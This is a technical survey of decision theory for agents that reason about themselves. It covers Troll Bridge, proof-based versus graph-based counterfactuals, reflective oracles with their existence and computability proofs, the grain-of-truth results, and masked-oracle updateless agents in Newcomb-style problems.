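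Demski answers that the troll can be adapted to the agent. If the agent crosses by default, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent reaches its default. If the agent searches in PA+1 and tries crossing first, the troll can test whether PA+1 is consistent. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses despite a PA proof that the agent won't cross, the problem is Fallenstein's with different payoffs, and an agent that tries staying first fails in every PA+ℓ. Such trolls are designed for a particular agent, as evil problems are, but they don't forecast what the agent does. They punish it only for crossing when its logic has failed, which never happens.

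Another reader defended the agent's reasoning that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and therefore that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski replied with an analogy from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move is bad. Demski's point was that a player should work out a move's consequences before judging it foolish. The reader answered that someone whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly be wary of moves that look good to bad players. Demski accepted this, and came to think that the proof-based agent might be more like the sensible player than the foolish one. He still criticized the probabilistic agent, which has no independent reason to think that crossing is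 foolish and could have taken a calculated risk.

A third position is that the agent and its observers should reason differently. Someone who knows the source code and sees the agent start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent itself, while it decides, should consider only what crossing would cause. Another commenter defended the agent, arguing that if its code implies that it won't cross and it crosses anyway, then PA is inconsistent, and that an agent that relies on PA has no independent grounds for dismissing this possibility. Demski did not find this absurd in itself, but objected that the agent expects the explosion only because it can prove that it expects it, and that thinking this way leads to bad results.

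Each defence explains why PA's theorem is true, but none shows that an agent should use a true theorem of this kind to choose. The theorem holds because the agent doesn't cross, a choice the agent makes because of the theorem.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski himself proposes treating counterfactual beliefs as subjective, like probabilities, with only a few rules of coherence. An agent may then prove that crossing implies disaster and still expect crossing to go well, so "it doesn't cross for the expected utility" no longer follows from "it has proved B". In an exchange under *Troll Bridge*, he adds that such beliefs should be based on experience, so an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges can trust that record. The drawback is that the agent's expectations may contradict its own theorems. A commenter objected that a troll could treat this as a dumb reason for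 crossing. Demski replied that such a troll merely punishes anyone who doesn't equate counterfactuals with implication.

The same commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it finds the proof. But the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other conclusions are still unreliable. Demski regards knowing when to stop as the unsolved problem of being updateless about logic.

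### Graphs instead of proofs

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein compare the proof-based approach with a graphical one. The graphical approach adapts a standard method of causal decision theory, which represents the world as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, one cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, sets the action to the one being evaluated, and follows the effects. The updateless version adds a node for the output of the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything that depends on it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent, setting that node changes both players' moves. Impossible antecedents cause no trouble, because cutting the arrows removes whatever made the action impossible.

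The hard part is drawing the graph. Soares and Fallenstein ask how the method would recognise a copy of the agent written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. They also describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. That opponent's node needs one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. Other agents may act on a rough model of the agent without containing its code. Nobody has a general rule for deriving these arrows from a detailed physical description of the world.

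Proof search makes the graph unnecessary. For example, a blackmailer might use the agent's original code to predict whether the agent will pay. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 without blackmail, −100 if the agent is blackmailed and pays, and −150 if it is blackmailed and refuses. UDT first looks for a proof that paying leads to 0 and finds none. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the blackmailer's copy of the agent would refuse too.

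On Troll Bridge the advantage is reversed. If the graph has no arrow from the agent's choice to the consistency of PA, then setting the choice to "cross" leaves PA consistent and the bridge standing. Leaving out that arrow seems right, but PA proves that crossing implies inconsistency, so whoever draws the graph needs a reason to ignore this implication while respecting the one between the agent and its copies. A commenter under *Troll Bridge* suggested giving logic an order of causation and accepting only proofs that don't run backwards along it, but no one has said what the order should be. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends a successor to updateless and timeless decision theory, and acknowledges that a full statement of this successor needs counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents.

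The proof-based approach is therefore exact but sometimes wrong, while the graphical approach gives the intended answers once someone supplies a graph that encodes them. Soares and Fallenstein consider neither satisfactory. They add that proof search works poorly when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent that maximizes expected utility would have to condition on taking a policy instead of proving what the policy implies. The agent would again be conditioning on an event of probability zero for every policy it certainly won't choose.

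## Reflective oracles: programs that predict each other

Proof search handles uncertain outcomes poorly, and an agent that relies on it can do badly when other players reason about its proofs. A reflective oracle lets programs work with each other's output probabilities instead. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines these oracles, proves that they exist as mathematical objects, and uses them to build causal agents that treat other agents as an ordinary part of the world.

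### Why a halting oracle is not enough

A program with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary program, but in general it can't predict a program that calls the same oracle. Suppose a device H could tell, for every program that may call H, whether that program outputs 1. By quining, one can write a program D that queries H about D, then outputs 0 if H answers "yes" and 1 if H answers "no", so H is wrong either way. A more powerful device would fail too, because the argument assumes only that D can call H and that H gives a definite answer.

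The same contradiction appears in games between programs. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins $1 if the choices match, and the second wins $1 if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails, but then the first should have predicted tails and played tails as well. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly and playing to win. If each program tries to simulate the other, neither finishes. Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, concluded that a machine can't both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game.

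Modal UDT avoids the contradiction because it uses its halting oracle only to check what PA proves, and PA doesn't prove some truths about what programs do. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs actually do, and it avoids the contradiction by giving some of its answers at random.

### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

Let O(M, p) be the oracle's answer to a query about a program M and a probability p. The answer is 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, possibly at random.

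Now let M be the program

M() = 1 − O(M, ½).

It queries whether it outputs 1 with probability above ½, and then does the opposite. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. M outputs 1 when the answer is 0, which happens with probability 1 − x. There are three cases:

- If 1 − x > ½, the oracle must answer 1, so x = 1. But then 1 − x = 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − x < ½, the oracle must answer 0, so x = 0. But then 1 − x = 1, a contradiction.
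- If 1 − x = ½, then x = ½, and the oracle is free to randomise in this way.

So the oracle must answer with a fair coin toss. M then outputs 1 half the time, which is the only probability at which the oracle may randomise on this query. If the program uses another threshold p between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives x = 1 − p, and the program outputs 1 with probability p.

The program N() = O(N, ½), which returns the oracle's answer about N's own output, has three solutions: the oracle can always answer 1, always answer 0, or toss a fair coin. Each answer is correct if the oracle gives it. The corresponding sentence of provability logic, A ↔ □A, has only one solution because of Löb's theorem. Nothing similar singles out one solution for N, so two reflective oracles can disagree about N and both be right.

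### The exact definition

The programs are probabilistic oracle machines, which can flip coins with any rational probability and call the oracle O. A query consists of such a machine M and a rational number p from 0 to 1. The oracle's answers to different calls are statistically independent, even when the calls repeat the same query, so its probability of answering 1 to each query describes it completely.

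Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O. Suppose M halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. Then O must satisfy two conditions:

P(M = 1) > p ⇒ O(M, p) = 1 with probability 1,

P(M = 1) < p ⇒ O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle "reflective on R" if it satisfies both conditions for every query in the set R, and "reflective" if it satisfies them for all queries.

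For machines that may run forever, the second condition changes to

P(M ≠ 0) < p ⇒ O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1,

where "M ≠ 0" includes the case in which M never halts. Consider a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5. Between these values it is free.

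An earlier version of the definition made the oracle return 0 for any program that doesn't halt with every oracle. The later version relaxed this requirement. According to jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, this made it much simpler to formalise Solomonoff induction, a universal method of prediction that gives weight to every program.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) adds a requirement that the original existence proof already satisfies. Each program must have a cutoff q, with the oracle always answering 1 for p below q and 0 for p above q. In the example, q can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. A program can approximate q by binary search, trying ½ first, then ¼ or ¾, and so on. If q is 0.4, the oracle treats the program as if it outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The oracle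 thus assigns a complete probability distribution to every program, even one that may never halt.

### Existence for finitely many halting programs

Take a finite list of queries (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ). Assume that each program on the list halts whatever the oracle answers and makes at most B oracle calls, all on queries from the list. Let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to query i. The point x = (x₁, …, xₙ) in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ then describes everything about the oracle that matters to these programs.

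Let gᵢ(x) be the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1 with this oracle. The probability of each possible sequence of answers is a product of factors xⱼ and 1 − xⱼ, and gᵢ(x) is the sum of these products, each weighted by the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1 after that sequence. So gᵢ is a polynomial and therefore continuous.

For each x, let F(x) be the set of points y in the cube such that, for every i,

- yᵢ = 1 if gᵢ(x) > pᵢ,
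- yᵢ = 0 if gᵢ(x) < pᵢ,
- yᵢ is any number from 0 to 1 if gᵢ(x) = pᵢ.

F(x) contains every set of answers that would be correct about programs that use oracle x. So x is reflective on the list exactly when its own answers belong to F(x), and we need a point x with x ∈ F(x).

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem supplies a fixed point. It applies to a map F from a non-empty, compact and convex subset of n-dimensional space to subsets of that set. Every F(x) must be non-empty and convex, and F must have a closed graph. A closed graph means that if points x¹, x², … approach x, points y¹, y², … approach y, and each yᵏ belongs to F(xᵏ), then y belongs to F(x).

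The cube is non-empty, compact and convex. Each F(x) is a product of single points and whole intervals, so it is non-empty and convex. To show that the graph of F is closed, suppose first that gᵢ(x) > pᵢ. Since gᵢ is continuous, gᵢ(xᵏ) > pᵢ for all large enough k, so the i-th coordinate of yᵏ is 1 for these k. Hence yᵢ = 1, as F(x) requires. The case gᵢ(x) < pᵢ is the same with 0 in place of 1, and if gᵢ(x) = pᵢ, any value of yᵢ is allowed. So a fixed point exists, and it is an oracle reflective on the whole list.

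The program that does the opposite of its forecast shows why F has to return sets. For that program, F(x) is {1} below x = ½ and {0} above it. A single-valued function would jump from 1 to 0 at ½ and could miss the line y = x. Because F(½) is the interval from 0 to 1, the graph has no gap and crosses the line at ½.

### Infinitely many programs, some of which never halt

This proof fails for arbitrary programs, because the probability of an output need not be continuous in the oracle's answers. For example, consider a program that repeats a query until it gets the answer 1 and then outputs 1. The program eventually outputs 1 if the oracle answers 1 with any positive probability x, but runs forever if x = 0.

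Fallenstein and colleagues therefore add a second set of unknowns. Besides the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, they assign each program M a number eval(M), meant as the probability that M outputs 1. They treat the state of a program after one step of computation as a new program. The conditions on eval look only one step ahead:

- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, then eval(M) = eval(N).
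- If M flips a coin or calls the oracle, eval(M) is the average of the values for the two resulting programs, weighted by their probabilities.
- If M halts with output 1 or 0, eval(M) is that output.

The oracle must answer 1 when eval(M) > p and 0 when eval(M) < p. For the program that repeats its query, the second condition gives eval(M) = x × 1 + (1 − x) × eval(M). If x is positive, eval(M) must be 1, and if x is 0, eval(M) can be anything.

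There are now infinitely many unknowns, but the space of their possible values is still compact and convex. Each one-step condition is continuous, so Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point. By induction on n, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within n steps. As n grows, these bounds become P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ P(M ≠ 0), so using eval(M) as the cutoff of M satisfies the definition.

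The proof also shows that for any set R of queries and any choice of answers to the queries outside R, there is an oracle that gives those answers and is reflective on R.

### A causal agent that uses the oracle

Suppose a world program W() contains an agent program A() with two actions, 0 and 1. Let W_A(a) be the outcome if the agent's action is replaced by a, so that W() = W_A(A()). A utility function u assigns each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. A causal agent chooses the action with the higher expected value of u(W_A(a)).

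The agent can't estimate these values by running W_A many times, since the world may contain other agents that try to do the same, and the simulations might never end. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

½ × [u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1]

and otherwise outputs 0. If action 1 has higher expected utility, E outputs 1 with probability above ½. If action 0 has higher expected utility, the probability is below ½. So the agent can simply be

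A() = O(E, ½).

The oracle is reflective on this query exactly when A chooses an action with maximal expected utility. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and so may the agent. The agent makes one oracle call and halts without ever running E, so other programs can safely call it. An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

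For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability ½ × (0.75 − 1 + 1) = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. Spurious proofs aren't a problem for this agent, because W_A specifies what each action would lead to. But someone has to supply W_A, just as someone has to draw the graph in the graphical approach to counterfactuals.

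In Newcomb's problem, a causal W_A replaces the agent's action but leaves the predictor's separate run of A unchanged. If action 1 is taking both boxes, E then outputs 1 with probability slightly above ½, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, like other causal agents. An updateless agent can instead use a masked oracle, which overwrites the answer to the agent's query and so also changes the prediction.

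### Equilibria and oracles

Now suppose the world contains n agents, each with its own utility function uᵢ. The outcome is F(A₁(), …, Aₙ()), where F is any program that combines their actions. Let Wᵢ(a) be the outcome when agent i takes action a and the other agents run as usual. Agent i plays O(Eᵢ, ½), where the program Eᵢ is defined as before from Wᵢ and uᵢ.

Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1. These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a two-action game, this means sᵢ = 1 if action 1 is strictly better against the other agents' strategies, and sᵢ = 0 if action 0 is strictly better. If the two actions are equally good, sᵢ can be any probability. sᵢ is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (Eᵢ, ½), and the oracle is reflective on that query exactly when sᵢ meets these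 conditions. So the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all n queries.

The converse also holds for any game with rational payoffs. Given a Nash equilibrium, let the oracle answer 1 to each query (Eᵢ, ½) with probability sᵢ. The more flexible existence result then extends these answers to a complete reflective oracle that makes the agents play that equilibrium. The correspondence between oracles and equilibria is one-to-one only for the answers to these n queries, though jessicata describes it as one-to-one without that restriction. Many complete oracles that differ on other queries produce the same equilibrium.

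In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. The first player, who wants to match, wins with probability s₂ by playing heads and 1 − s₂ by playing tails. So

P(E₁ = 1) = ½ × [s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1] = s₂.

The second player wants to differ, and the same calculation gives P(E₂ = 1) = 1 − s₁. If s₂ were above ½, the first player would always play heads, and the second would then always play tails, which makes s₂ = 0. If s₂ were below ½, the first player would always play tails, and the second would always play heads, which makes s₂ = 1. So s₂ = ½, and since the second player randomises only if it is indifferent, s₁ = ½ too. The players toss no coins to choose their actions, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

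A coordination game has more than one solution. Let both players get 1 if both choose action 1, ½ if both choose action 0, and nothing if they differ. For the first player,

P(E₁ = 1) = ½ × [s₂ − ½(1 − s₂) + 1] = ¼ + ¾s₂,

which is above ½ exactly when s₂ is above ⅓. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the second player. This leaves three possibilities:

| Oracle's answers | s₁ and s₂ | Expected payoff to each player |
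|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| always 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 1 with probability ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

All three oracles are reflective, and the agents can't choose between them. An agent whose oracle always answers 0 is right to expect the other player to choose 0. So the oracle determines which equilibrium occurs, which game theory usually leaves to convention or some further principle. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, because defecting always pays $1 more. Two of these causal agents therefore both defect even if their programs are identical, whereas two identical copies of modal UDT cooperate.

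Fallenstein and colleagues relate their condition to ratifiability, an idea of James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, who also used causal decision theory to justify random strategies. An action is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent takes into account that it is choosing that action. Against a perfect predictor in matching pennies, neither heads nor tails is ratifiable, but a fair coin toss is.

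The connection with games also gives a second existence proof for a finite list of queries. One can turn the list into a game with n × (2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria are reflective oracles, and then find an oracle with any algorithm for computing equilibria. For the program M() = 1 − O(M, ½), the game has three players. The main player's probability of playing 1 stands for the oracle's probability of answering 1. A second player, the copy, supplies an independent sample with the same probability:

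- The main player gets ½ for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 1 if the copy plays 0 and nothing otherwise.
- The copy gets 1 if it makes the same move as the third player.
- The third player gets 1 if it makes the same move as the main player and the copy makes the other one.

If the copy plays 1 more often than the main player does, the third player prefers 0, and so the copy does too. At equilibrium the copy therefore plays 1 as often as the main player. If both play 1 with probability x, playing 1 earns the main player 1 − x and playing 0 earns it ½, so x = ½, as before.

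### Players that have to learn about each other

These agents know each other's programs, whereas a Bayesian player usually starts with only a prior over the strategies its opponents might use and learns from what they do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that in an infinitely repeated game, such players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, provided each player's prior contains a "grain of truth". Roughly, this means the prior gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use.

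The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that satisfies this condition for players who choose their best responses. If all players have priors over the class, their best responses must also belong to it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed time, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any prior over these strategies has the same form, but this is no longer true if the class also contains "tit for tat", which repeats the opponent's last move. The class of all computable strategies fails too, since a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the opponents it considers.

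Programs with access to a reflective oracle form a class that contains best responses to mixtures of its own strategies. The oracle turns each program into a complete strategy, so the strategies in the class can be listed. A program with the oracle can compute a weighted mixture of them, and it can also compute a best response to that mixture, for the same reason that the causal agent works. A program can estimate the long-run value of each action as closely as it likes, but it can't establish from estimates alone that two values are exactly equal. So the player defines a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ × (value of the first action − value of the second + 1) and queries the oracle with threshold ½ to choose between the actions. If the values are equal, either action is optimal.

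This also explains how Bayesian players can come to randomise. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but that response is typically outside the class. Wyeth and colleagues show that when very impatient players repeatedly play matching pennies, their play approaches the equilibrium in which both choose each side half the time.

This result is consistent with earlier theorems that seemed to rule it out. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can satisfy a certain combination of conditions. One condition is that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that uses only actions the random one plays with at least some fixed probability. The oracle's class doesn't meet this condition. It contains a strategy that, for every program t in a list of all programs, does the opposite at step t of what program t would most likely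 do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of the listed programs, so at some step it takes an action that the opposing strategy never takes there.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. They proved that rational players can't learn to predict each other in matching pennies if small random amounts are added to the payoffs, because two actions then almost never have exactly equal value and the players don't randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has freedom in how it treats programs that don't halt, so it can adjust the players' expectations until the two actions have exactly the same value.

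### Players that don't know the game

Bayesian players who don't know what game they are playing may never reach equilibrium, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players play matching pennies without knowing it. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Each player's prior assigns very high probability to receiving zero reward forever after any departure from its pattern, so neither experiments or discovers its mistake. The second player could win far more by responding to the first player's pattern.

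Thompson sampling avoids this. A player draws one possible environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts optimally for that environment for a while before drawing again. This makes the player explore enough to learn. If all players use it in a computable game, then for every ε > 0, the probability that any given player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The guarantee covers only situations that arise, because players can't learn how others would behave in situations they never see.

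### How computable the oracles are

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method for finding one. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a computer can produce a sequence of guesses for each of the oracle's answer probabilities, and the guesses converge to the right value, but there is no general way to tell how close the current guess is.

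The algorithm lists all queries in order. At stage k, it fills in a table of answer probabilities for the first k queries, using multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs the programs in these queries for k steps with the table in place of the oracle. Whenever a program calls the oracle, the algorithm returns each answer with slightly less than its probability in the table and otherwise stops the run without output. This ensures that it never overestimates how likely an output is. It rejects the table if an output is already probable enough to force a different answer. Otherwise it moves to stage k + 1, where it may change each existing entry by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no acceptable extension exists, it goes back and tries another table.

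The search can't fail, because the fixed-point proof guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives an acceptable table at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the algorithm returns to it only finitely many times, and the stage's table eventually stops changing. These final tables converge to a reflective oracle.

No reflective oracle is fully computable. If one were, a program T could calculate, to within ⅓, the oracle's probability of answering 1 to the query (T, ½), without calling the oracle. T could then output 0 if the estimate is above ½, and 1 otherwise. Since T contains no randomness, the oracle must give a definite answer about it. The estimate is accurate enough to identify that answer, so T outputs the opposite and the oracle is wrong.

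The same argument shows that reflective oracles can't generally serve as halting oracles. With a halting oracle, a program can find the limit of any limit-computable sequence to any desired accuracy. If programs could use the limit-computable reflective oracle to decide halting, they could therefore compute that oracle's answers, and T would again contradict it.

Other reflective oracles may not even be limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle can assign any distribution to a program that never halts, so for every probability distribution over infinite sequences, some reflective oracle makes that distribution computable. By contrast, *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant that answers correctly only about programs that finish quickly.

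### What the 2025 paper repairs

The 2016 paper suggested that its class satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but it did not construct the required class of strategies or prove the claim. It also stated that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper, construct the class, prove convergence in known repeated games, and show that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

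Solomonoff induction's prior, which gives simpler programs more weight, poses one difficulty because a computer can approximate its weights only from below. To predict the next action, a player has to divide the probability of the history with that action added by the probability of the history so far. With only a lower bound on the denominator, it can't get a reliable lower bound on the ratio. According to a comment under *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, an earlier construction works only for weights that a program can estimate to any chosen accuracy.

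The 2025 solution uses a program Q that refers to itself. Let w be the weight of a strategy π, and let ζ be the complete strategy into which the oracle turns Q. Q obtains the denominator ζ(past) by querying the oracle about Q. It then outputs each possible next action with probability

Σ w × π(past) × π(next | past) / ζ(past),

where the sum runs over all strategies π in the class. The oracle can only add to these probabilities when it completes Q, so ζ(next | past) is at least this large. Multiplying both sides by ζ(past) shows that ζ gives every history at least w times the probability that π gives it. The mixture therefore takes every strategy in the class seriously, and it belongs to the class itself.

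Thompson sampling needs more than this, because the weights in a simplicity prior can add up to less than 1, and a player that draws an environment according to them may sometimes draw nothing. Leike and colleagues had called this shortfall unimportant when they built their mixture. Wyeth and colleagues prove the Thompson sampling result for weights that add up to 1 and that a program can estimate to any accuracy. They leave the more general case open.

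They also extend the definition from two possible outputs to any finite number, so that players can have more than two actions. Each program then has one cutoff per output, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. They adapt the fixed-point proof and the search algorithm to match, and correct a detail of the search. In the 2016 definition, the algorithm lowers each answer's probability by 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ at stage k. The proof that the estimates only rise from stage to stage requires 2⁻ᵏ, so the new version uses that amount.

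Reflective oracles also apply to agents that predict their own actions. Self-AIXI, an idealised learner from 2023, chooses each action by predicting its later actions instead of planning them. The argument that it learns to act well assumed that its own strategy belongs to the class of strategies it considers, but didn't give such a class. Reflective oracles provide one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related oracle, built around a universal predictor, to give agents that are part of their environment a grain of truth.

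All these results assume that the players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A player who predicts itself can reasonably use the same oracle for itself and its surroundings. Players with different oracles might each hold consistent beliefs and still expect different equilibria. In the coordination game, for example, one player's oracle might always answer 1 and the other's always 0.

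## Updateless choice by overriding an oracle's answer

A causal agent with a reflective oracle defects against an identical agent that shares the oracle, and it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. These choices follow from how the agent evaluates an action, not from the oracle itself. The agent considers changing that one action while every copy and prediction of it stays the same. Jessica Taylor, one of the three people who introduced reflective oracles, proposed changing the oracle's answer to the agent's query instead, which also changes everything that uses the answer. The resulting agent takes one box and cooperates with an exact copy of itself. But it fails to recognise a copy written even slightly differently, whereas modal UDT can recognise such copies.

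### The two formalisms side by side

| | Modal UDT | Agents with a reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can ask | Is sentence X provable in PA? | Does program M output 1 with probability above p? |
| What resolves self-reference | Fixed points of modal formulas, which are unique | Kakutani fixed points, often several |
| How chance enters | Through the ranking of outcomes by expected value | Through coin flips in programs and random answers from the oracle |
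| What "if I did a" means | PA proves that a implies the outcome | The world program runs with a in place of the agent's action, or with the oracle's answer overridden |

There is no known theorem that translates one formalism into the other, and similar agents can act differently in the two. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent does, and by Löb's theorem two FairBots cooperate. A natural counterpart cooperates if the oracle answers that its opponent cooperates with probability above ½. Two of these programs, with 1 for cooperation, satisfy

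A() = O(B, ½), B() = O(A, ½).

The two agents may both always cooperate, both always defect, or each cooperate half the time. All three outcomes are consistent with a reflective oracle, and there is no analogue of Löb's theorem to guarantee that both always cooperate.

In a comment on agilecaveman's *A closer look at program based UDT* (2015), a reader suggested using a reflective oracle to decide whether programs halt, including programs that call the same oracle. This would have linked reflective oracles to modal UDT, which needs a halting oracle, but a reflective oracle can't reliably decide halting. Let M run some program and output 1 if the program halts. If the program halts, the oracle must answer 1 to the query (M, ½). If it never halts, the oracle may give either answer. So an answer of 0 shows that the program runs forever, but an answer of 1 doesn't show whether it halts.

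In both formalisms, agents reason about a world that contains them. The world can run the agent, but the agent cannot run the world, so the modal agent relies on proofs about the world and the reflective-oracle agent makes a single oracle call. The formalisms also share some history. Taylor, who posts as jessicata, traces reflective oracles to a logical construction by Fallenstein, in which agents predicted each other with a "reflective truth predicate". Paul Christiano suggested replacing the logic with Turing machines. In both formalisms, it is also hard to define what would follow from an action that the agent does not take.

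### Two runs of the world

Taylor's agent has the same outer form as the causal one, A() = O(E, ½), where E is a program that compares the agent's two actions. The two agents differ only in E. Taylor assumes this form for convenience and does not show that it is general enough.

A masked oracle is a reflective oracle O with its answer to one chosen query overwritten. In the general definition, the new answer is 1 with some chosen probability q, and all other queries get the same answers as before. Let O₁ be the masked oracle that always answers 1 to the agent's own query (E, ½), and let O₀ be the one that always answers 0. Under O₁ the agent always takes action 1, and under O₀ it always takes action 0. If W is the world program and u the agent's utility function, E outputs 1 with probability

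½ × [u(W run with O₁) − u(W run with O₀) + 1],

averaged over any randomness in the two runs.

E can carry out these runs with access only to O. It obtains its own source code by quining, so it can run W and detect when W calls the oracle about (E, ½). E answers those calls with 1 in the first run and 0 in the second, and passes all other calls to O. W never has to run E, so the process doesn't loop forever as long as W halts under both masks.

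The formula requires utilities between 0 and 1, as in the causal agent of Fallenstein and colleagues. The difference then lies between −1 and 1, and adding 1 and halving gives a probability. For payoffs in dollars that range from L to H, one first subtracts L and divides by H − L. The subtraction cancels when E compares the two runs, so if D is the payoff under O₁ minus the payoff under O₀, on average,

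P(E = 1) = ½ × [1 + D / (H − L)].

As with the causal agent, a reflective oracle then answers with the better action, and it may randomise if D is zero.

### Newcomb's problem

Taylor writes Newcomb's problem with two separate calls to the same query. Action 1 is taking both boxes.

```
def W():
    x = O(E, 1/2)    # the choice
    y = O(E, 1/2)    # the prediction
    return 1000*x + 1000000*(1 - y)
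```

Under O₁ both calls return 1, so the agent takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and the payoff is $1,000. Under O₀ both calls return 0 and the payoff is $1,000,000. So D is −$999,000. Possible payoffs range from $0 to $1,001,000, which gives

P(E = 1) = ½ × (1 − 999,000 / 1,001,000) ≈ 0.001.

The oracle must answer 0, so the agent takes one box. The call that produces the prediction also returns 0, and the agent gets the million. Without the rescaling, the formula would give −499,499.5, which is not a probability.

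A causal agent changes x but not y, so D is $1,000 whatever the prediction. P(E = 1) is therefore about 0.5005, and the agent takes both boxes.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In Taylor's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, action 1 is defecting, and the first player's payoff is x − 10y, where x is its own move and y is the other player's. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 10. Newcomb's payoff has the same form, apart from a constant, with a small gain from the agent's own action and a large loss from the other call.

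If both moves come from the query (E, ½), the payoff is 1 − 10 = −9 under O₁ and 0 under O₀. Payoffs range from −10 to 1, so P(E = 1) is ½ × (1 − 9/11) = 1/11. This is below ½, so the oracle answers 0 and both players cooperate. For a causal agent the probability would be ½ × (1 + 1/11) = 6/11, and both would defect.

"Exact copy" is meant literally here. Suppose each player cares about its own payoff, so the first uses a program E₁ that contains x − 10y and the second uses a program E₂ that contains y − 10x. The game is symmetric, and the programs differ only in whose payoff they contain. But (E₁, ½) and (E₂, ½) are different queries, so masking one leaves the other's answer unchanged. Each player calculates that defecting gains it 1, so both defect. They cooperate only if the second player runs the first player's comparison program, including the first player's payoffs. This is natural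 in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is trying to forecast the agent, but less so for two players with their own interests.

### Counterfactual mugging

Taylor's examples do not include counterfactual mugging, but her recipe gives a definite choice there too. Let action 1 be the policy of paying $100 on tails. On heads, Omega calls the agent's query to find out whether it would have paid:

```
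def W():
    if flip(1/2) == "heads":
        return 10000 * O(E, 1/2)   # Omega's forecast
    else:
        return -100 * O(E, 1/2)    # the agent's choice
```

Under O₁ the agent receives $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, an average of $4,950. Under O₀ it gets nothing on either side. Payoffs range from −$100 to $10,000, so

P(E = 1) = ½ × (1 + 4,950 / 10,100) ≈ 0.745.

The oracle answers 1, and the agent pays.

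The agent pays because the world program W includes both outcomes of the coin flip. E flips the coin afresh in each run, even if the real coin has already landed on tails. If W were replaced with its tails branch, D would be −$100, P(E = 1) would be about 0.495, and the agent would refuse. The modal encoding of this problem also depends on keeping both branches, but someone has to calculate the expected value of each outcome and rank the outcomes beforehand, whereas here the average comes from running the program. If the coin is biased, only the probability used in the flip has to change.

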